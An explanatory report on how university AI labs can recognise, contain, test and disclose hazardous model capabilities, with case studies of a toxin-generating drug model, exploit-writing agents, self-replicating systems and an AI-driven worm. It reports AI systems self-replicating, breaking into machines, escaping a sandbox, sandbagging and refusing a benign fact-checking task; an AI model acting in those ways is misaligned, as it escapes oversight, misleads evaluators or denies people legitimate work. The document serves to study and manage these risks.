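# How academic AI labs should respond when they discover hazardous model capabilities

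## What is a hazardous capability, and why do university labs find them?

A hazardous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help a person, or the model itself, cause severe harm. The standard examples come from biology, chemistry and computer intrusion. Large AI companies look for such capabilities before they release a model, and a dozen of them have published policies on what they will do when they find one. University groups and public research institutes also train, adapt and test models, and they occasionally discover hazardous capabilities. Few universities have a procedure for this, so the lab has to work out for itself whether the finding is real, who may see it, which committees and laws apply, whom to tell, and what it can still publish or release.

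In biology, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the government-backed report of the same name. In computer security, a model might find a vulnerability in real software and write code to exploit it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft voluntary guidelines, lists success at this among the results that can bear directly on real-world risk. The usual example for autonomous action is replication. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies, describes it as a model's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn the money to keep running.

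How dangerous a capability is depends on how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do using other available tools. Researchers call this increase uplift, or marginal risk. A chatbot that recites a textbook chapter on toxins provides almost no uplift, because the same chapter is available in a library.

The definition leaves open which other tools to compare a model with, and that choice can determine whether a capability counts as hazardous. OpenAI's policy uses the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the increase in risk beyond that from existing models or other technologies. Suppose a lab fine-tunes a model until it designs proteins as well as the best one already on the web. The uplift may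 be large compared with the tools of 2021, but there is none compared with what is already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's policy to a coding model, includes a comparison with recent models. On chemical and biological tests, the model performed at or below the level of open models of similar ability, such as gpt-oss-120b. That is a fair reason to think one more release changes little. But using this baseline means assuming that the earlier releases were acceptable, so a lab that reports uplift should name its baseline.

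Most of the work that leads to these discoveries is dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but whose results could also be used to cause harm. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that a model that designs antibodies to bind an influenza surface protein could also help someone make a virus bind better to human cells. Publishing a paper about a model can also create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for testing AI agents, omits its "Screening Evasion" prompt from publication as a precaution against such risks.

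### Capabilities, failed safeguards and ugly output

University researchers often report that they have "broken" a model. They usually mean that they have jailbroken it, using prompts that get round a safeguard, such as the model's training to refuse certain requests. A successful jailbreak shows that the safeguard failed, but it doesn't show that the model has a dangerous capability, and sometimes the model has none.

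The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft counts a model as dual-use even if technical safeguards stop users from reaching the unsafe capability. It classes weak safeguards separately, as "model flaws". The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a weak filter. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters (its weights), nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

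A third category is ordinary harmful output, such as insults, falsehoods, or alarming text that doesn't help anyone do anything. Microsoft's policy gives its lowest risk rating to a model that answers questions about weapons with information that is already public. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that adversarial testing tends to stop as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a user could do more harm with it than without it. A frightening transcript is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself establish a hazardous capability.

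Which harms count as "severe" is partly a matter of convention. Most company policies concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research, but Cohere's policy also covers insecure code and discriminatory outputs, and the U.S. draft includes sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults.

### Three routes to a discovery

What a lab can do about a hazardous capability depends heavily on how it came by the model.

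On the training route, the lab built the model itself. It holds the weights, training data and code, and nobody else has a copy until release. This is the strongest position a lab can be in, but Hanke and colleagues note that if the training data and code are open, someone else can retrain the model even when the weights stay private, perhaps with an AI agent doing much of the work.

The adaptation route starts from other people's models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that 253 were fine-tuned from an existing model, 58 of those from a single family of protein models called ESM-2. A lab may also connect models to one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, warns that general-purpose agents may help users rebuild capabilities that a biological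 tool's developers had filtered out or withheld. The hazard may then come from the combination, with no single developer responsible. The lab controls its own version and method, but the models it built on stay public, so others can repeat the work once they know it succeeds.

On the testing route, the lab examines another organisation's model through a paid interface or by downloading its weights. The lab owns little beyond its prompts and results. If the developer hosts the model, it can fix the problem, and the lab's main decision is when to tell the developer. If the weights are public, neither the developer nor the lab can recall them.

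| Route | Weights | Data | Publication | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Full control until release | Controls its own data, not public sources | Lab decides | Lab chooses whom to tell; no outside developer exists |
| Adaptation | Controls only its own version | Controls its fine-tuning data | Lab decides, but the method may work as a recipe | Lab can tell the base model's developer, who cannot recall public weights |
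| Testing | None over the original | Controls its prompts and results | Lab decides, within any access terms it accepted | Lab can tell the developer, who can act if it hosts the model |

A lab can move from one row of the table to another in an afternoon. A group that tests an open-weight model and then fine-tunes it to see whether the safeguards survive ends up with a more dangerous model than the one it downloaded. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft assigns separate roles to initial developers, downstream adapters, outside evaluators and academics, and its entry for academics mostly covers research on safeguards and measurement. But a university group can take on any of those roles, including the developer's.

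### How a company handles this, and what a university lacks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards and to conditions for stopping. For example, OpenAI's policy on biology, as METR quotes it, sets a "High" threshold for models that give novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company tries to draw out a model's full ability during evaluation so as not to underestimate it. If the model reaches High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment, and it does not release the model until the safeguards are sufficient. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers help to experts in developing highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches Critical,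 even if it never plans to release it. Meta's policy goes further by requiring the company to stop development if a model reaches Meta's own critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

The thresholds have led companies to act without proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

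However, AI companies have no finished system that universities could simply copy. All twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 included deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight specified when the company would halt development. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that METR had compared. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic conceded that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

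A university normally lacks four things that these policies assume. One is a decision-maker. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews and approves the harm scenarios behind each threshold. In a university, the decision falls by default to the principal investigator, who also needs to publish the paper. Hanke and colleagues say that investigators might not flag a model if doing so would cost them resources or future funding.

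Eleven of the twelve companies also commit to protecting model weights from theft, some of them against increasingly sophisticated attackers. An academic lab rarely has its own security staff and may store its weights on a cluster that many other groups use.

Evaluation and safeguards also cost money, so Hanke and colleagues consider both less feasible for many academic developers. Expertise can be easier for universities to find. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that AI developers may have no one who can judge a chemical or biological risk, but a university with a virology department may already employ someone who can.

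Perhaps the largest gap between companies and academic labs is control over deployment. A company that runs its model on its own machines can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Academic labs usually release their models as downloads, so they lack this control. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of the models came with open code for running them, 23% came with open weights, and 3.8% were available only through a hosted interface. 95% of the frontier language models in the survey had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

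These gaps remain despite developers' good intentions. According to Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, more than 100 people, many of them academic developers, signed a pledge to evaluate their models for safety and security concerns before release. The pledge did not define which capabilities to look for. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for 2.5% of models, and most of those were frontier language models. Some labs may have checked their models without publishing the results, but probably too few to make risk assessment common.

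### Why small scientific models matter

University labs can produce dangerous biological design models, which train on sequences or structures to predict or generate proteins, genomes and other biological molecules. They are unlikely to produce dangerous general-purpose chatbots, because no university can match the computing budget of a frontier company.

Pannu and colleagues drew up a list of what to look for in such models. They started from the experimental outcomes that a 2024 US policy on risky life-sciences research had singled out for review, and asked what an AI model would have to do to bring each one about. Their Category 1 has nine outcomes:

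- making a pathogen more transmissible
- making it more virulent
- making a toxin more toxic, or producing a new one
- making a pathogen or toxin more stable in the environment or easier to spread
- changing the hosts or tissues it affects
- making it harder to detect
- making it resistant to drugs or other treatments
- defeating existing immunity
- making a host population more susceptible

Category 2 covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and Pannu and colleagues would test for it first. Its four entries are making a pathogen more transmissible in humans, making it more virulent in humans, making it better at evading human immunity, and creating or acquiring a potential pandemic pathogen, including an eradicated one. Several entries in both categories also cover methods for generating data to train a model with these capabilities, so the list can apply to a lab that has no model.

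Pannu and colleagues deliberately chose capabilities over a list of named pathogens. A list of organisms is clear, but it misses a model that could confer a dangerous trait on an organism nobody thought to include. Capabilities are vaguer. A lab cannot run "design of transmissibility characteristics" as a test, and Pannu and colleagues accept that someone still has to turn each entry into a measurement with a threshold. In May 2025 they judged that researchers had fully realised and validated only one of their examples, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity. Hanke and colleagues cite a later advance, in which researchers used genomic language models to help generate new genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria).

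Little of this needs a large computer. The smallest training runs in Epoch AI's survey took about one day on a single graphics processor, and the largest biology-specific runs used around a hundredth of the computation of frontier training. Three MIT graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 at predicting molecular structures. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black give that example in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* and estimate that AlphaFold 2, which probably cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices, could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The data behind it, a public archive of protein structures that small labs can use for free, took decades and roughly $12 billion to assemble. Rules that apply only above a very large amount of computation can therefore miss these tools,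 a problem that GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* raised early on.

The dependence on data can also be an obstacle, because cheap computation cannot create the data for a harmful task where none exist. Righetti and colleagues think this may be a strong bottleneck, though they are unsure how far that holds across problems.

Universities build most of the publicly documented biological models, though companies lead among the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) thinks recent commercial investment could move more of the work into industry. For now, a dangerous biological model from outside the large companies would most likely come from an academic group.

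It might not surprise that group, either. A general-purpose model picks up abilities its developers never planned, but a scientific model is usually built for a specific purpose. Researchers built EVEScape, for instance, to predict which viral mutations escape the immune system. That capability is useful for designing vaccines, and it is also on Pannu and colleagues' list. When the hazardous capability is the intended result, as it is here, the lab can anticipate it before training starts.

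Researchers disagree about how often such capabilities create real danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence at the time did not support the popular fears, since a biological attack also requires materials, facilities and laboratory skill. It still recommended shifting scrutiny from general-purpose models to those built for biology. The evidence on general-purpose models has since changed. By June 2026, *ABC-Bench* had found that AI models matched or beat experts on some of its tasks. An attack still requires those other resources, though, and Hanke and colleagues, who want more oversight, agree that most biological models pose no substantial risk. A typical lab in this field may never discover a hazardous capability, which helps explain why so few have planned for it.

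## What have researchers done when they found one?

Researchers have published several findings of hazardous capabilities since 2022, five of them in enough detail to compare. The first came from a small drug company, and the other four came from university researchers, sometimes working with outside partners. The five groups made very different choices about whom to warn and what to hold back.

### A drug-design model that produced nerve agents

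Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the weapons treaties. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that designs drugs with AI, to talk about how someone could misuse its methods. The company's researchers had never considered the question, so they tested it by setting MegaSyn, their molecule-design model, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than publicly known agents, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a presentation by the company's chief executive, Ekins, on the resulting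 2022 paper.

Nobody synthesised the molecules, so their toxicity remains a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, and that this hazard doesn't depend on whether those particular molecules are toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says past weapons programmes repeatedly showed that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice, and she thinks regulation on this evidence could be premature. Both points seem right. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, but the company needed only open data and a 2015 Mac to produce the list. The experiment is also out of date as a measure of AI. General-purpose agents can now operate some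 specialised scientific tools for their users, so repeating it may take less skill.

Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They stopped there, without narrowing down the list or testing anything. Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved their paper before they submitted it. They left some details of the method out of the paper but let the journal's reviewers see them, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. The process took five months, and Ekins says the paper was accidentally published before anyone had told the authors.

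The US government took an interest mostly after publication. Ekins lists a White House meeting in the month the paper became news, a talk to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons) and a phone call from the FBI. Ekins and his co-authors recommended that developers offer such models through a hosted interface and share code only on request. They also wanted a hotline for reporting people who develop toxic molecules for non-therapeutic uses, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Ekins has since asked of the publication, "should it have even happened?", and wants researchers to weigh benefits against risks before they start such work.

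The redactions probably stopped few people. MegaSyn builds on open-source software and resembles it, so a competent imitator could likely have managed without the missing details, though having them would have saved some time.

### GPT-4 and known software flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, University of Illinois, 2024) tested whether AI agents could break into software through publicly known flaws that some users had not yet patched. The researchers reproduced 15 such flaws in an isolated environment. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts, though only 40% of single attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none.

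Memorisation is unlikely to explain the agent's success, because the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert. The human figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers assumed both the wage and the half-hour per flaw.

The group told OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts to the public, and they agreed to share the prompts only on request. They published most of the rest, including the kinds of tools the agent had and the length of its code, which was just 91 lines.

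Fang and colleagues compared their agent with a weaker one from another research group and suspected that the prompt explained most of the difference. They couldn't be sure, because the other group had not released its agent's details. Anyone trying to explain the Illinois result had the same problem, because its prompt was missing.

The result didn't stay exceptional for long, and the 2024 figures are now useful mainly as a record of how quickly agents improved. In a follow-up study, the same group used teams of agents to exploit flaws that nobody had yet made public, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). By April 2026, Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software by itself, and the company restricted access to approved partners, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI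 escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026).

### Self-replication at Fudan University

In December 2024, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves without human help. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported this in two systems, built on open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. A second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported it in 11 of the 32 systems tested.

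The Fudan group published openly and in alarming terms. In the first paper's abstract, the group warned of AIs that take over computers, "form an AI species" and collude against humans. The group called for international governance in its abstracts, which don't mention a private warning to Meta or Alibaba. Such a warning would have done little about the copies of their models already in circulation.

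The claim was contentious because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had assessed their own models on replication tasks and judged the risk minimal. The Fudan group says that it followed the same evaluation protocol and that some of the models it tested were weaker.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates whether a system seeks to copy itself from whether it can, and cites a 2025 experiment in which an open-weight model succeeded 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target machine. With that access, a model only has to move files and start a program. Without it, the model first has to break in, which is much harder and matters more for the scenario in the Fudan abstract. The 2026 paper reports that models can now both break in and copy themselves. Later experiments have therefore also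 overtaken the first Fudan paper, providing more worrying evidence than it did and making its warning look less far-fetched.

Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. A lab that defines danger by company policies may therefore find that its result no longer counts as dangerous, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

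### The Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on a test built by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC, and two nonprofits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. They worked with 57 virologists to write 322 multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that go wrong, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). They aimed for questions that a person could not answer by searching the web. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, according to Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

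The group sent its results to the major AI companies months before publishing them in April 2025. OpenAI told Chow that it had added safeguards against biological misuse to its newest models, and that these blocked 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations in a thousand-hour testing campaign. xAI published a risk framework that acknowledged the study and listed safeguards the company would "potentially utilize". Anthropic reported its models' scores without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment.

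The group limited the hazard mainly through the test's design. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions cover practical methods that could help both legitimate and malicious users, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. A score is also fairly safe to publish, because knowing that a model got 43.8% doesn't help anyone grow a virus.

The months of private notice gave companies time to prepare safeguards, but the public could use many of the tested models throughout. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers makes a related complaint, arguing that developers should start building safeguards before a test proves the danger because the work takes months. Its claim that public access to such models increases biological risk "by orders of magnitude" is harder to accept. The commentary reasons that a few hundred people used to have these skills and hundreds of millions now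 have access to them, which assumes that a would-be attacker mainly lacks expert advice. The test doesn't measure whether a model helps anyone with the other requirements, such as materials and facilities.

Developers have since used the test on newer models. In November 2026, the developers of a model called Beam ran it on the test's text-only questions, on which experts score 21.1%, and ranked it among the best performers.

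### The Toronto worm

The best-documented university case is *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), for which Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a computer worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so users could stop them by patching those flaws. The Toronto worm uses a language model to devise a different attack for each machine. It runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The model is a free, open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. In 2024, every open model in the Illinois study had scored zero.

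The Toronto group ran the worm 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it broke into 23.1 of them and copied itself to 20.4. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The paper gives the share of machines broken into as 73.8%, and news reports repeated "nearly three-quarters", but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities that the worm correctly identified.

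This network was an easy target because every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran active defences, and nothing divided the network into separate zones. In *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly notes that real companies have monitoring and other barriers that could change the outcome dramatically, and that a worm carrying large model files produces traffic defenders can spot. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, calls AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" and expects their odd behaviour to trigger defences. The experiment is good evidence that small models can drive a worm, but much weaker evidence of how far one would spread through a well-run company.

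Before publishing, the researchers sought guidance from several university offices, including those for research and information security. They also told Canadian science, security and defence bodies about the work, and asked how to disclose it without helping attackers. These conversations shaped how they contained the project, reviewed it before publication and planned access to it. They withheld the code, the model's name and much of the agent's design. They had also decided early on not to give the worm any way to hide itself.

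Withholding the design made sense given what Guan and colleagues had found. They argue that small models already reason well enough for such attacks and mostly lack information, which the software around the model can supply. Anyone can download the model, so the software was the part that was hard to get. But withholding the design also means that other researchers cannot repeat the experiment from the public paper. To help them, the group planned to release its test environment, and the university has been working on a process for vetted researchers to request the code for defensive work.

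On the lab's page about the worm, Guan and colleagues justify publishing by saying that criminals and states are probably doing similar research and that "not disclosing these findings would be unethical". Nicolas Papernot, who leads the lab, says in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that he felt compelled to go public as early as possible so that people could protect themselves. In September he was still calling for openness about threats and for researchers to probe AI systems before attackers do, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*.

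### Who decided, and did withholding last?

| Case | Who shaped the decision | What they held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design model, 2022 | The authors, Spiez Laboratory, the journal | Details of the method | Similar software was already public |
| Illinois, 2024 | The authors, at OpenAI's request | The prompts | Newer models overtook the result within two years |
| Fudan, 2024–25 | The authors | Published openly | Others reported stronger results in 2026 |
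| Virology test, 2025 | The authors | Explicitly hazardous material, excluded from the test | Some companies added safeguards; developers still use the test |
| Toronto, 2026 | The authors, with university and government advice | Code, model name, much of the design | Related work had appeared a month earlier |

In all five cases the researchers made most of the decisions. Only the Toronto researchers describe a review inside a university, and they refer to "appropriate offices" without naming a standing committee for dangerous AI results. In the 2022 case, the conference's host and a journal provided the outside check. At Illinois, the request to withhold came from OpenAI, whose model the researchers had tested. OpenAI knew the model well, but it also had a commercial interest in how the public saw it.

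A researcher working alone may have no check on the decision to publish. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how AI agents can identify people in supposedly anonymous interviews released by Anthropic. The harm is smaller, but the decision was similar. The author notified Anthropic, withheld the detailed prompts and code, and judged that publishing added limited risk because attackers could easily discover the technique themselves. The Toronto group relied partly on the same argument, which may well be correct in both cases. But people who want to publish have a reason to believe it, and they can't easily test it because they can't see what attackers already know.

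Withholding seems to have protected particular details better than it contained the capability. Nobody needed the Illinois prompts to build better hacking agents, because the models improved. The Toronto researchers kept their code private, but a separate group had already described models that hack and copy themselves in a May 2026 report. Some were open-weight models small enough to run on one or two graphics processors. When a capability comes from general progress in AI, withholding by one lab probably delays others by months at most. Withholding may be more effective for a specific product, such as the list of 40,000 molecules, because a better model doesn't make the list public and someone who wants one still has to generate it.

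The details can also become safe to share once someone has fixed the problem. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) covers attacks that spread through the software people use to run AI agents. Its authors told the maintainers first, left the products' names and the working attacks out of the paper, and promised to release more after fixes or on an agreed date. The Toronto group had no such date to offer because its worm can use many different weaknesses, some as ordinary as reused passwords, and no single vendor could end the threat with a patch.

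### The cases that leave no record

These five cases are a biased sample, because a lab that finds something dangerous and tells nobody leaves no public record. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared some of his chatbot conversations about biological weapons with a reporter but withheld others that he felt were too dangerous. The public knows about the withheld conversations only because he mentioned them. Other researchers may have deleted a model or dropped a project without telling anyone.

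The bias makes it hard to judge either publishing or withholding by its results. Published findings are mostly ones whose authors thought they could publish safely, so a lack of visible disasters among them is weak evidence about what would happen if every lab published. If a lab withholds a finding and nobody else makes it, outsiders never learn that withholding worked, but they can see that it failed as soon as another group publishes the same thing.

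Another gap in the sample is that no lab in the four university cases trained the dangerous model itself. The Illinois, Fudan and virology groups tested other people's models, and the Toronto group built software around one, so none of them had a developer's control over the model. Some biology teams have acted on a risk they could foresee. The developers of the Evo 2 genome model left certain viruses out of its training data, and a 2025 *Science* paper on DNA-synthesis screening put its sensitive details under managed access. A more useful precedent would be a university lab that trained a model, found an unexpected danger in it and then had to decide whether anyone else should have it, but none of these five cases provides one.

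## How can a lab confirm the finding and contain it?

A lab should contain a suspected hazardous capability before trying to confirm it. A week's pause does little harm if the alarm is false, but if the hazard is real and the weights leak during that week, they can't be recovered. Many alarms will be false or exaggerated, so the first steps have to be easy enough for a researcher to take on suspicion alone.

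The closest official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies wrote it for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which they call "super intelligence" agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. A protein model that designs a better toxin on request is not covered, because it did what the researcher asked. Much of the advice on access, evidence and shutdown still applies, because the lab has to control running jobs, copies and logs in either case.

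### The first days

The table separates the agencies' recommendations from inferences, which extend their advice to a university lab in ways no official source states.

| Step | What the lab does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the runs | Stops training, testing and scheduled jobs, and saves their state | Guidance on shutting down undesired activity; inference where the model has not misbehaved |
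| Restrict weights and logs | Cuts access to the few people who need it and finds stray copies | Guidance on least access and on channels for copying weights; inference for outputs |
| Keep a record | Notes what happened, when, and who has seen it | Guidance on collecting and retaining evidence; inference on the format |
| Limit who knows | Tells only people with a task to do | Inference from the least-access rule |
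| Name one decision-maker | Gives one person authority over access, tests and restarting | Guidance on preparing staff; inference on whom to choose |
| Avoid shared and public channels | Keeps details off shared drives, public issue trackers and preprints | Inference |

A pause has to cover more than the current job, because similar training runs may be queued and a co-author may be running the same model on another cluster. A lab can pause quickly even when the investigation is slow. When Anthropic suspected in July 2026 that its models had reached the internet during tests, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began investigating, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It identified three incidents the next day, a Friday, and notified the affected organisations the following Monday.

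A lab that pauses work on a model can keep one encrypted copy offline and decide whether to delete it after someone has reviewed the finding. Erasing the model before then, as a worried student may want to do, would destroy evidence the reviewer would need and would not remove copies elsewhere.

Copies tend to accumulate in places people don't think of as storage, such as automatic backups, notebook files, online experiment-tracking dashboards and accounts that synchronise with a public model library. The outputs need at least as much protection as the weights. In the 2022 drug-design case, the list of molecules was arguably more sensitive than the software that produced it.

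It helps to keep the dangerous prompts and outputs in an encrypted file, separate from a plain log of the dates, model version, settings, location of each copy and names of everyone informed. The log then contains nothing that would help an attacker, so the lab can show it to an administrator or a lawyer.

At first, probably only four people need to know: the person who found the problem, the principal investigator, a system administrator and an expert in the relevant field. The lab shouldn't use the small group as a way to avoid review. US policy sets a 24-hour deadline for some reports about life-sciences research, so the lab has to check on the first day whether it applies.

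The decision-maker should not have co-authored the paper, which usually rules out the principal investigator. A department head or research-security officer would be better placed, with a named deputy to cover absences.

Shared drives often give access to whole departments, including people who left years ago. A public issue tracker may email a post to every subscriber before its author can remove it, and a preprint can spread within hours. Hosted chatbots are easier to overlook. A researcher who pastes a suspicious output into one to ask whether it would work has disclosed it to another company and may not get an answer. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused, and he finished the checking by hand.

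### Four ways to test the finding

A lab needs a more specific claim to test than "the model is dangerous." *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying the harmful outcome, the person attempting it, the resources that person already has, and the obstacle the model removes. The evaluator then asks how much faster or more reliable the attempt becomes, which obstacles remain, and whether defenders also benefit. CSIS notes that this resembles the approach to marginal risk in the draft misuse guidelines from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute. For example, a lab might test whether the model lets a trained virologist without computational skills find immune-escape mutations that the best public tool misses.

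The lab should then repeat the original result, ideally with someone who didn't produce it. A scoring bug or a test answer that leaked into the training data can look like a breakthrough. If the lab gets the same result again, there are four main ways to investigate it, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

Running a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, can take as little as an afternoon. It shows whether the model can do the task under those conditions and how it ranks against others, but not whether a person could use the answers. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a model can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, and even a model incapable of that may do badly because the researchers prompted it poorly.

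In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw out the dangerous behaviour and judge the outputs. They can spot a protocol that reads well but would fail at the bench, which automated scoring may miss. Their skill also distorts the result, because experts easily correct model mistakes that a novice may not notice. Biosecurity specialists also disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds, so one virologist's alarm is not enough to confirm the finding, and it would be better to have two specialists score the outputs separately.

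The third method is to give existing tools the same task. Without this comparison, results can be badly misleading. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes an early experiment in which three small groups of students used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic. The experimenters concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. When RAND researchers included such a group in a study with 45 participants, the teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. A simple comparison for a biological design model is to run the best public tool on the same inputs and have someone score both sets of outputs without knowing which tool produced them.

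A controlled uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and measures how well they do. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone, to see whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on its answers. Their main measure is people's success rate with the model divided by their success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people succeed five times as often with the model. Such a trial comes closest to answering the question, but it takes months and has to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and few labs could run one in response to a finding.

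### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

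The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus carrying a fluorescent marker. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

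The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, but the 95% credible interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

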